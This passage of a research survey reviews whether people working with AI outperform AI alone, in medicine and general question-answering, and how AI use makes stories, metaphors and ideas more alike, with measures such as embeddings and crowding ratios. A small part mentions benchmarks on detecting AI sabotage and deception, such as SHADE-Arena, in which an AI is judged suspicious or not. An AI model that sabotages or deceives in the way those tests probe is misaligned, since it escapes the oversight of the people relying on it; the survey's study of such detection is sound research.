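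Later trials found more augmentation, but still no reliable advantage over the AI alone. *AI Consilium* summarises two of them. In one, on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, from 2026, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but again did not clearly outperform the AI. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* found the same pattern in a small comparison of five cases, where physicians averaged 28.97 points alone and 33.62 with AI, while the AI alone averaged 33.80.

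Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, tried to pool the evidence up to June 2025. They found ten eligible studies, but few measured the same thing. Two reported diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate is that clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect, helpful or harmful.

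In two other studies that reported overall scores for diagnosis and management, the language model raised scores by 4.88 percentage points (interval 0.65 to 9.12). But Wang and colleagues estimate that the result of a new study would probably fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. They found no overall time saving across three studies. Clinical documents improved in quality but had factual error rates of about 26–36%. These are all comparisons with unaided clinicians, so even precise estimates would show only augmentation. In studies that also tested the AI alone, joint work did not consistently beat it.

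Joint work has succeeded more clearly in writing. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* describes a study at one hospital in which thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Some were written by physicians, some by an AI, and some were AI drafts that physicians had revised. An estimated 85.4% of ratings for the revised drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 64.6% for the physicians' own texts and 53.3% for the AI's. This fits the idea that creative tasks suit joint work. It fits equally well with the idea that people add most when the AI is no better than they are, because the AI's own texts scored no higher than the physicians'.

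Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases and recorded images. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites one of the few randomised studies close to ordinary clinical work, in which staff searched patients' records for candidates for cancer trials. Staff using AI were as accurate as staff who read the records by hand, and much faster. The AI added nothing by the measures used in this literature, which cover only accuracy, but a hospital would probably value the time saved.

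### Skill with AI as a separate ability

An average joint score mixes up the difficulty of the questions, people's ability to answer them alone, and their ability to work with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann separate these with a method from educational testing. In their data, each person answered three questions alone and then nine in conversation with a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The method assumes that

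chance of a right answer = logistic(ability − difficulty)

where the logistic function converts any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each person gets one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and each question gets two difficulties in the same way. Three answers reveal little about one person, so the model pulls individual estimates towards the average, and Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the whole group.

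In Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. With either model, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. An earlier analysis on the project page gave gains of 29 and 23 points, so the figures depend on the statistical model.

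People generally cannot improve on a stronger AI. The GPT-4o result is an exception, probably because participants could converse with the model instead of receiving a fixed answer.

People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but the correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was only 0.34, and the rankings changed a good deal. The variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than without, because the weakest participants gained the most. Part of this reduction is an artefact of the test, since someone who already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve.

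If participants differ in their skill with AI, a study that recruits people only for their expertise may understate what a human-AI pair can achieve. However, these results come from multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and two models from 2024. They don't show whether the same skill matters with a model that rarely needs correcting.

### How much people could add to GPT-5-mini

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for complementarity on a much wider range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They took 1,886 items from nine existing tests and collected answers from more than 420 online workers and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2025. For each item, they used the AI's most common answer out of 20 and the majority answer from several people. They dropped one test because the AI got 98.3% of it right, set aside 40% of the remaining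 items to tune their methods, and tested the methods on the other 952.

| Test | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
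| SHADE-Arena (detecting sabotage) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (detecting deception) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All 952 items | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Xu and colleagues first combined people's answers with the AI's without letting people see the AI's answers. A computer rule used people's answer only when the AI was unsure and people were confident enough, and otherwise used the AI's. The best of several versions of the rule scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone, a gain of about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. Reporting the best version also slightly overstates the gain.

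Combining human and AI answers could not have improved accuracy much. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored only about 78%. If their errors had been unrelated, the 8.9% would have been nearly 16%. People tended to fail on the same items as the AI, mainly because some of the tests were hard for both.

Still, the rule captured less than a twentieth of that 8.9%. It relied on confidence, and the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the three tests of deception and sabotage, the AI's confidence gave no indication of whether it was correct. These were also among the tests where people could contribute the most. In Hidden Agenda, for instance, people noticed attempts at manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats.

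The researchers then tried to help people on 191 items where the AI was least confident. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 items kept for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not a significant change. People had mostly learned to copy the AI, but complementarity depends on the items the AI gets wrong.

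For another group, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the long texts and by 10 on looking up facts, but fell by 42 on advanced science. Each of these figures comes from at most about 20 questions. Accuracy on deception did not change. When the question was whether an AI giving gardening advice was behaving suspiciously, the model produced smaller questions about gardening rather than about the AI's behaviour.

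The participants were online workers, not experts. A physicist would have done far better on the science questions and might have corrected more of the AI's errors. A stronger model would have left fewer errors to correct.

### What a stronger AI does to the room for gain

Few experiments have varied the strength of the AI while keeping the task the same. The most extensive is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks that took 20 to 60 minutes. Some worked alone, and others used one of 13 language models of different sizes. Graders marked the work from 0 to 7. The study also made a comparison with AI alone, but only on tasks that a model could complete without taking actions in other software.

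People without AI averaged a grade of 3.52. The weakest models scored about the same alone, at 3.3 to 3.7, and people using them reached about 4.3, which is clear complementarity. People using the strongest models also reached about 4.3, although those models scored between 5 and 6 alone, with the best above 6. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its own grade by about half a point but did not improve the grades of people using it.

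*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* concludes that participants made the strongest models' work worse. That may be too harsh, because the AI's own answers came from separate runs and may have been better than anything the participants saw. Someone who asks for help with only one paragraph, or leaves half of the brief out of the prompt, gets a poorer answer to begin with. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers another explanation, using a mathematical model in which people misjudge how fast AI is improving and misdirect their effort. Whichever explanation is right, the employer gets work graded 4.3 when the model could have produced a 6.

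The result also weakens the case that creative tasks favour joint work, because the tasks were largely open-ended and whether people added anything depended on how good the model was.

A simple calculation suggests why complementarity gets harder to achieve as AI improves. In Xu and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong on 31.1% of items, and people were right on about 29% of those, or 8.9% of all items. If a better AI were wrong on only 10% of items and people could still correct 29% of its errors, they would correct it on only about 2.9% of all items.

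| | GPT-5-mini | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 68.9% | 90% |
| Most that people could add, in points | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Share of the AI's right answers that people could wrongly overrule before losing the whole gain | 13% | 3% |

With the better AI, people who caught every error they could catch would still make decisions worse overall if they rejected more than about one in 30 of its right answers. The experiments on reliance suggest that people reject good advice far more often than that. The assumption of 29% is also probably too high, because a strong AI's remaining errors are likely to be on questions that people also find hard. The pattern agrees with *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, whose model allows complementarity only until the AI passes a certain level, unless people use it better.

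In some fields, AI already outperforms people by a wide margin. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with several AI systems on about 150 primary-care cases. For the choice of diagnostic tests and examinations, physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 and Anthropic's Opus model scored 90.3. The study did not test physicians working with the AI, so the scores show how much physicians could gain by using it, but not whether they could improve on its performance.

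Average scores may miss some of what people contribute. One referee of an early version of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper argued, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors. On this view, joint work could be worthwhile even if it slightly lowers average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the published paper and suggest measures that weight each error by how serious it is.

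The argument holds only if people catch the serious errors. In the primary-care comparison, 4.7% of Opus's cases were rated poor or very poor, against 20.7% of the physicians', so people are not necessarily safer in the worst cases. They might still catch the AI's worst mistakes, since these could differ from their own. Testing this would take a much larger experiment than any of those above. If an AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases, 10,000 decisions would include only about ten such errors for people to catch or miss.

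## How homogenisation is measured

Fogliato and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement among radiologists. Kappa works when people choose from fixed options, but stories, essays and product ideas have none, so researchers have to decide what makes two of them similar before they can measure homogenisation.

### A property of a set of outputs

Homogenisation means that different people's outputs are less varied than they would have been without the AI. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing as features that essays may come to share.

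Homogenisation is separate from low quality, as in the example of the good but very similar cover letters. Variety does not guarantee quality either, since a set of random sentences would be extremely varied. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) tested diversity measures on shuffled and nonsensical sentences as well as good ones, and concluded that researchers should consider quality whenever they evaluate diversity.

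Homogenisation also differs from repetition within one person's work. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people for ten ideas each for fitness products, and asked GPT-4o for ten ideas in each of 99 separate sessions. Within a session, GPT-4o moved on to new types of product about as quickly as a person did, so a user who saw only one session would not have noticed a lack of variety. But the sessions resembled one another, and together they covered only 89 combinations of purpose, psychological need and product form, compared with 208 for the people.

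Those sessions show one model repeating itself, which is still not homogenisation, because nobody used the ideas. Many studies measure only such repetition. For example, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compared 50 answers from the same model to the same question and traced their similarity to the first stage of training, before developers teach a model to follow instructions. Such repetition can cause homogenisation only if many people adopt what the model suggests.

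### Shared words and similar meanings

The simplest measure is word overlap. One version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the total number of distinct words in both. "Time is a river that carries us away" and "Time is a thief that carries us away" share seven of nine words and score 0.78, although they compare time to different things. The river sentence scores 0 against "The years flow past like water" because they have no words in common, although the image is nearly the same. Other versions count shared sequences of words, and are good at finding copied phrases, but they also compare wording rather than meaning.

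*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) distinguishes diversity of form, meaning how texts say something, from diversity of content, meaning what they say. Word overlap mainly measures form. To measure content, researchers usually use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a neural network produces for a text. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. If each list is an arrow in space, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

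cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Researchers usually average the similarity of every pair of texts in a set, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 texts. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a common definition of diversity as the inverse of this average. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) instead scores each participant by the average similarity of their story to everyone else's.

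Wording still affects embeddings. In Deng and colleagues' data, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, worded differently, had a similarity of only 0.37. Two of GPT-4o's ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) acknowledges that its own measures also cannot distinguish a new idea from an old one in new words. A group of writers could therefore raise their embedding diversity by paraphrasing, even if all their stories kept the same plot.

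Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, checked embeddings against human judgement. Eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot answers, with three ratings per pair. The similarity of whole-text embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with perceived similarity of meaning, where 1 means both rank the pairs identically. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave 0.61, and a measure of shared word sequences gave 0.54. With only 90 pairs, the order of these three is uncertain, but the results give no reason to prefer whole-text embeddings. Those embeddings also had no significant correlation with perceived similarity in form, such as length and use of lists.

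The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of models released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between different models' answers shrank by 10% when measured with whole-text embeddings but grew by 9.6% when measured with sentence matching. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* uses a set of measures chosen in advance, which prevents researchers from picking whichever one gives the most striking result.

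### Counting ideas

Another approach is to sort outputs by idea and count the groups. Deng and colleagues had language models assign each product idea to one of nine purposes (such as strength or recovery), one of nine psychological needs (such as fun or convenience) and one of ten product forms (such as an app or a wearable device), which allows 810 combinations. Two suggestions to eat more fruit count as the same idea even if their wording differs. The gap between people and GPT-4o was still large by this method, but embeddings made it look two to three times as large.

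The number of distinct ideas depends on how finely someone draws the categories. A smart jump rope and a smart rowing machine that both track progress would probably count as one idea here, though a company that makes rowing machines might consider them different. Finer categories would separate them but would also count trivial differences as new ideas. Human judgement does not fully resolve this, because Jain and colleagues found that people disagree about which stories are meaningfully different.

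A plain count also ignores how common each idea is. Suppose 100 people write metaphors about time and produce ten different ideas. Each idea might appear ten times, or 91 people might write about a river while the other nine each think of something else. The count is ten in both cases. The effective number of ideas corrects for this:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is an idea's share of the outputs, and the sum covers all the ideas. The result is the number of equally common ideas that would be as varied as the outputs. It is 10 in the first case and 1.65 in the second.

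The effective number does not show how the ideas are distributed. A value of 2 can mean two equally popular ideas, or one very popular idea and many rare ones. It also ignores how similar the ideas are, so it treats a river and a tide as no more alike than a river and a pickpocket. The Vendi score accounts for similarity by calculating an effective number from the similarities between outputs, but if those similarities come from embeddings, faults in the embeddings affect the score.

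*emb-diversity* (2026) used the Vendi score to compare about 800 human essays with about 800 AI essays on the same topics. For style, the human essays scored 3.3 and the AI essays 1.57. For meaning, the scores were much closer, at 89.0 and 83.8. This is weak evidence that the AI essays were as varied in content as the human ones, because the average cosine similarity between essays was only about 0.18 in both sets, which suggests that most pairs were about different topics. Variety in the essay questions may therefore have hidden a lack of variety in the answers.

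### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Comparing answers to the same question avoids that problem, but such answers always have something in common. The researcher therefore needs to know how similar they would be without homogenisation.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots, and had many language models answer a selection of them 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models repeat themselves and one another, which they called the "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing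 time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated questions are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic, some vocabulary and often a length, so they will score as far more similar than answers to unrelated questions. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared, Schaeffer's team looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified these pairs by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the idea in each text.

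| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to embedding groups | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Pairs in general, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers contain the same idea, because 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also score that high. But pairs in general do so two to three times as often, so some effect remains. This gap may be slightly understated, because the figures in the bottom row come from a run that used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

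Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In the 2,150 answers from the original study's models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers therefore have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main groups.

This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more original. Two of the 750 new answers picked at random would both contain a river about 65% of the time. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23, but mainly because some models offered several in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.86, lower than the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. However, time was an unusually favourable topic for finding similar answers, because it produced the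 least variety within individual models of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, not a significant change, although the labelling model could not classify many of the reworded answers. A researcher relying on embeddings alone would have reported a much larger increase in variety than the effective number of ideas supports.

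The reanalysis shows that the 0.8 threshold does not separate repeated ideas from different ones, and that the two-group description was wrong. It does not show whether the models are less varied than people, because neither study had a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would if asked. Jiang and colleagues accept in their October 2026 revision that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

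Collecting a human baseline has become harder because participants may use AI. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but did not use the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Deng and colleagues began with 121 people and excluded the 22 who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens. If some AI answers remain in a human baseline, people will probably look more alike than they are, and the gap between people and models will look too small.

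Studies of narrower tasks do have human baselines, and they find that models' output varies less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in the answers' structure. When Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, the gap in the variety of first ideas roughly doubled.

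### Crowding compared with people

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, build the human baseline into the measure itself. They want developers to be able to estimate the risk of homogenisation before anyone uses a model. They define crowding as the average similarity between two outputs from the same source, on a scale from 0 to 1. One source is a group of unaided people, and the other is a model that answers the same request repeatedly. Two quantities compare them:

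excess crowding = model crowding − human crowding (or zero, if the model is less crowded)

diversity ratio = (1 − model crowding) ÷ (1 − human crowding)

Suppose people's texts have an average similarity of 0.60 and the model's have 0.80. The excess crowding is 0.80 − 0.60, or 0.20. The diversity ratio is (1 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.5, so the model's texts are half as varied as people's. A ratio of 1 or more means the model adds no crowding beyond what people produce by themselves.

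Azad and Baten then estimate what the excess costs someone whose work loses value when others produce something similar:

cost = value of being distinctive × (1 − e^(−number of other users × excess crowding))

In the example, a person who uses the model loses 18% of the value of being distinctive if one other person also uses it, and 86% if ten others do. Using the model is worthwhile only if it improves their work by more than this loss. A model can therefore be worth using for the first person who adopts it but not once everyone has.

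The cost formula is less well founded than the ratio. It treats an excess similarity of 0.20 as roughly a 20% chance that two texts clash, but somewhat similar texts can both keep their full value. The result also depends on the scale. Azad and Baten convert cosines to their scale by adding 1 and halving, so 0.60 and 0.80 correspond to cosines of 0.2 and 0.6. With the raw cosines, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the excess would be 0.4 and the cost with ten other users would be 98%. Because the cost keeps growing with the number of users, even an excess of 0.01 would remove 99% of the value once 500 other people used the model. The formula is most useful for showing that crowding gets worse with adoption, and its exact percentages deserve little weight.

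### Three models and three tasks

Azad and Baten tested three models on short stories, unusual uses for everyday objects, and slogans for a new smartphone. The human baselines were 87 stories from Reddit, 3,047 uses from 109 people and 659 slogans from 95 people. Each model produced 50 outputs for every story prompt, object or slogan request. The last column shows the ratio when the researchers had the model write as a variety of personalities.

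| Task | Model | Diversity ratio | Excess crowding | Cost with ten other users | Ratio with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 84% | 0.62 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 78% | 0.70 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.16 | 81% | 0.72 |
| Unusual uses | GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 85% | 0.51 |
| Unusual uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 94% | 0.74 |
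| Unusual uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.14 | 76% | 0.77 |
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 96% | 0.93 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 73% | 0.96 |
| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.14 | 74% | 0.93 |

With the ordinary prompt, every model's responses were clearly less varied than people's on every task. No model was the most or least varied across all tasks, so a single diversity score for a model would be misleading.

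The comparison is fairest for stories, because each author wrote only one. In the other two tasks, people listed several ideas and the researchers picked one of each person's at random, while the models gave a single idea per request. A person's sixth slogan may be less obvious than their first, which would make people look more varied than if they had each given only one. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Deng and colleagues compared only first ideas and still found people more varied.

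Azad and Baten repeated the analysis with measures suited to each task. For stories, they had a language model summarise each plot in one sentence and compared the summaries. The ratios rose to between 0.51 and 0.59, so some of the similarity came from the prose, but the models' plots were still more alike than people's. For slogans, all three models reused words and phrases more than people did.

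For unusual uses, the answers were sorted by idea, and crowding was the chance that two answers contained the same use. The ratios were 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These look much better than the embedding results, but when repeated ideas are rare, the ratio can be near 1 even if the model repeats ideas much more often than people do. For example, if two people had the same idea 5% of the time and two of the model's answers did so 10% of the time, the ratio would be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Researchers should report the two crowding figures as well as the ratio.

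**Persona prompts.** Personas built from 32 combinations of personality traits raised the ratio in eight of the nine cases, most of all for GPT-5.4's slogans. The exception was GPT-5.4 on unusual uses, where the ratio did not change significantly. The prompts specified a different tone as well as different creative choices, and embeddings reflect both, so some of the gain may come from style.

Deng and colleagues' results suggest that personas can change the ideas too. They gave each GPT-4o session a different ordinary person to imitate, such as a retired politician or a newly trained software engineer. The sessions covered 208 combinations, as many as the human group. When the sessions imitated 99 well-known fitness entrepreneurs instead, they covered only 164. But these gains come from giving each session a different persona, so if thousands of users copied the same persona prompt from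 a website, their outputs could be as similar as before.

### From a model's outputs to people's work

All these figures measure what a model offers, so they predict joint outputs only if people use it. In the earlier example, human crowding was 0.60 and model crowding was 0.80. If everyone consults the model but only half submit its text and the rest write their own, only a quarter of pairs consist of two model texts. If all other pairs have a similarity of 0.60, average crowding is 0.65, and the excess is 0.05 instead of 0.20. By Azad and Baten's formula, the loss with ten other users then falls from 86% to 39%.

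Light use could even increase variety by adding ideas that few people had thought of. If a fifth of people submitted the model's text, and the average similarity between a model text and a human text were only 0.50, overall crowding would be 0.58, slightly below the unaided level. As more people adopted the model's ideas, the benefit would disappear and crowding would rise above 0.60.

Real users also rarely send a model identical requests. A job applicant who describes their own career will get a different letter from the next applicant's, so repeating one neutral prompt may exaggerate crowding. Editing can reduce crowding further, or leave it unchanged if people alter the wording but keep the idea. Azad and Baten accept that the interface and users' expertise and editing all affect the final work. They suggest using the ratio to decide which models and prompts are worth testing in an experiment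 with people.

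## What experiments have found about homogenisation

When people write with AI, their work usually becomes more alike, especially if the AI supplies the ideas. The average effect is small, and some ways of using AI seem to avoid it.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked without AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and usefulness without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its readers and how likely a publisher was to develop it. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those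 written without AI, and less creative writers gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, this similarity averaged about 90.0 without AI. It was 0.87 points higher in the one-idea group and 0.72 higher in the five-idea group. The larger increase is less than 1% of the score without AI. Some later papers describe it as a 10.7% rise in similarity, but that figure is a share of the range of scores among unaided stories. The effect was still not negligible, because short stories all score close together on this scale. The published standard errors imply that the increase was roughly half a standard deviation.

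Stories from the AI groups were also about four points closer to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were, so the writers probably built on its suggestions. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) found a similar loss of diversity in essays. Participants wrote about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. Some worked alone, and others could accept, edit or reject suggestions from a language model. Essays written with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, were more alike in both vocabulary and content than essays written without a model.

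de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted output would score higher than a randomly chosen unaided one about 59% of the time, against 50% if AI made no difference. The result held up in their sensitivity analyses, and publication bias does not explain it.

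Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the homogenising effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem probably has fewer obvious solutions, so an AI is more likely to offer different people the same one. Most of the studies involved text, so the average effect may not apply to other media such as music.

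### A story passed along a chain

If AI makes work more alike, it matters which parts people do themselves. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested this with stories written in six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. At each stage, the person or AI saw the original writing prompt and the previous stage's output, and was told to make the story as creative as possible. For some stories, a different person handled each stage. For others, separate runs of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did all the work. For the rest, people took one role and the AI took the others.

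The experiment had 333 participants and produced 427 stories, counting drafts and revisions separately. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. Each story's diversity was one minus its average embedding similarity to the other stories of its kind that started from the same prompt.

| Who did the work | Creativity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People at every stage | 4.35 | 0.53 |
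| AI at every stage | 5.10 | 0.19 |
| AI, with a person planning | Between 4.54 and 5.33 | 0.358 |
| AI, with a person drafting | Between 4.54 and 5.33 | 0.278 |
| AI, with people reviewing | 5.33 | 0.214 |
| AI, with people revising | 4.54 | 0.401 |

A human planner closed about half of the diversity gap between the all-AI and all-human chains. Human revisers closed slightly more of it, but their stories had the lowest creativity ratings of the four mixed arrangements. Human reviewers barely affected diversity because the AI revisers mostly did not act on their comments.

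Human-planned stories and human-drafted stories were about equally diverse at the draft stage. The AI's revisions then reduced diversity by 0.04 in the human-planned stories and by 0.076 in the human-drafted ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI kept most of the story elements in a human plan but expressed them differently. Human drafters worked from an AI's plan, so more of the variety they added may have been in the wording, which the AI then rewrote.

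The revisions in the all-human chains also differed from those in the all-AI chains. A language model labelled each change. In the human chains, 14% of changes removed an element of the story and 8% transformed one. In the AI chains, 44% of changes only reworded something. Two AI chains that started from the same prompt produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. On that prompt, one human chain produced a happy story about an AI waking up, and another produced a story about scientists who are afraid that an AI will wake up.

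Li and colleagues conclude that human planning preserves the creativity of AI writing while adding diversity. The evidence is strong for diversity but weaker for creativity. After correction for multiple comparisons, creativity ratings for the chains with a human planner did not differ significantly from those for either the all-AI or the all-human chains. The experiment had only 24 chains of each kind, so it could have missed some loss of creativity from human planning.

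Some of the variety in the human writing also had little value. One person ignored the prompt and described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned him into an AI experiencing consciousness for the first time, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Revision reduced diversity in the all-human chains by 0.11, and some of that loss may have come from improvements like this.

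The AI's settings probably exaggerated the gap in diversity between people and AI. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo with less randomness than the default and with the same random seed each time, which tends to make outputs more alike. When they repeated the all-AI chains with the default randomness and new seeds, diversity rose but stayed below the human level at every stage. The ranking therefore seems to hold, but a human planner might add less diversity to a chain when the AI's outputs are already more varied.

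### Ideas and wording

An experiment with metaphors also found that the loss of diversity depends on who supplies the ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through their most boring class, and to explain each one briefly. About half of the participants were native English speakers. One group worked alone. Another saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing. The third group thought of their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested explanations for them.

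The table shows how similar the metaphors were to the average of their group, without the explanations. Higher figures mean less variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Suggested metaphors clearly reduced variety, while suggested explanations had no significant effect. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, each AI group was more homogeneous than the group without AI. People who had their own ideas kept them, but their wording became more similar.

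Dong and Yakura report that non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when unaided, but that this difference was no longer detectable when the AI suggested metaphors. This is weak evidence that the AI removed the difference, because a direct test of whether it had shrunk was not significant.

Non-native speakers in the AI groups could choose to work with GPT-4o in their own language, and 84 of 228 did. Their metaphors, translated into English at the end, were slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who worked in English. Working in one's own language may bring different images to mind, but the people who chose to do so may also have differed in other ways.

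The arrangement that is best for variety may not appeal to every writer. Native speakers received higher ratings for originality and fit whether the AI suggested metaphors or only explanations, so they could gain from AI without a significant loss of variety. Non-native speakers received higher ratings for fit when the AI suggested metaphors, but did not benefit significantly when it suggested only explanations. Suggested metaphors also improved the least original work more than the most original.

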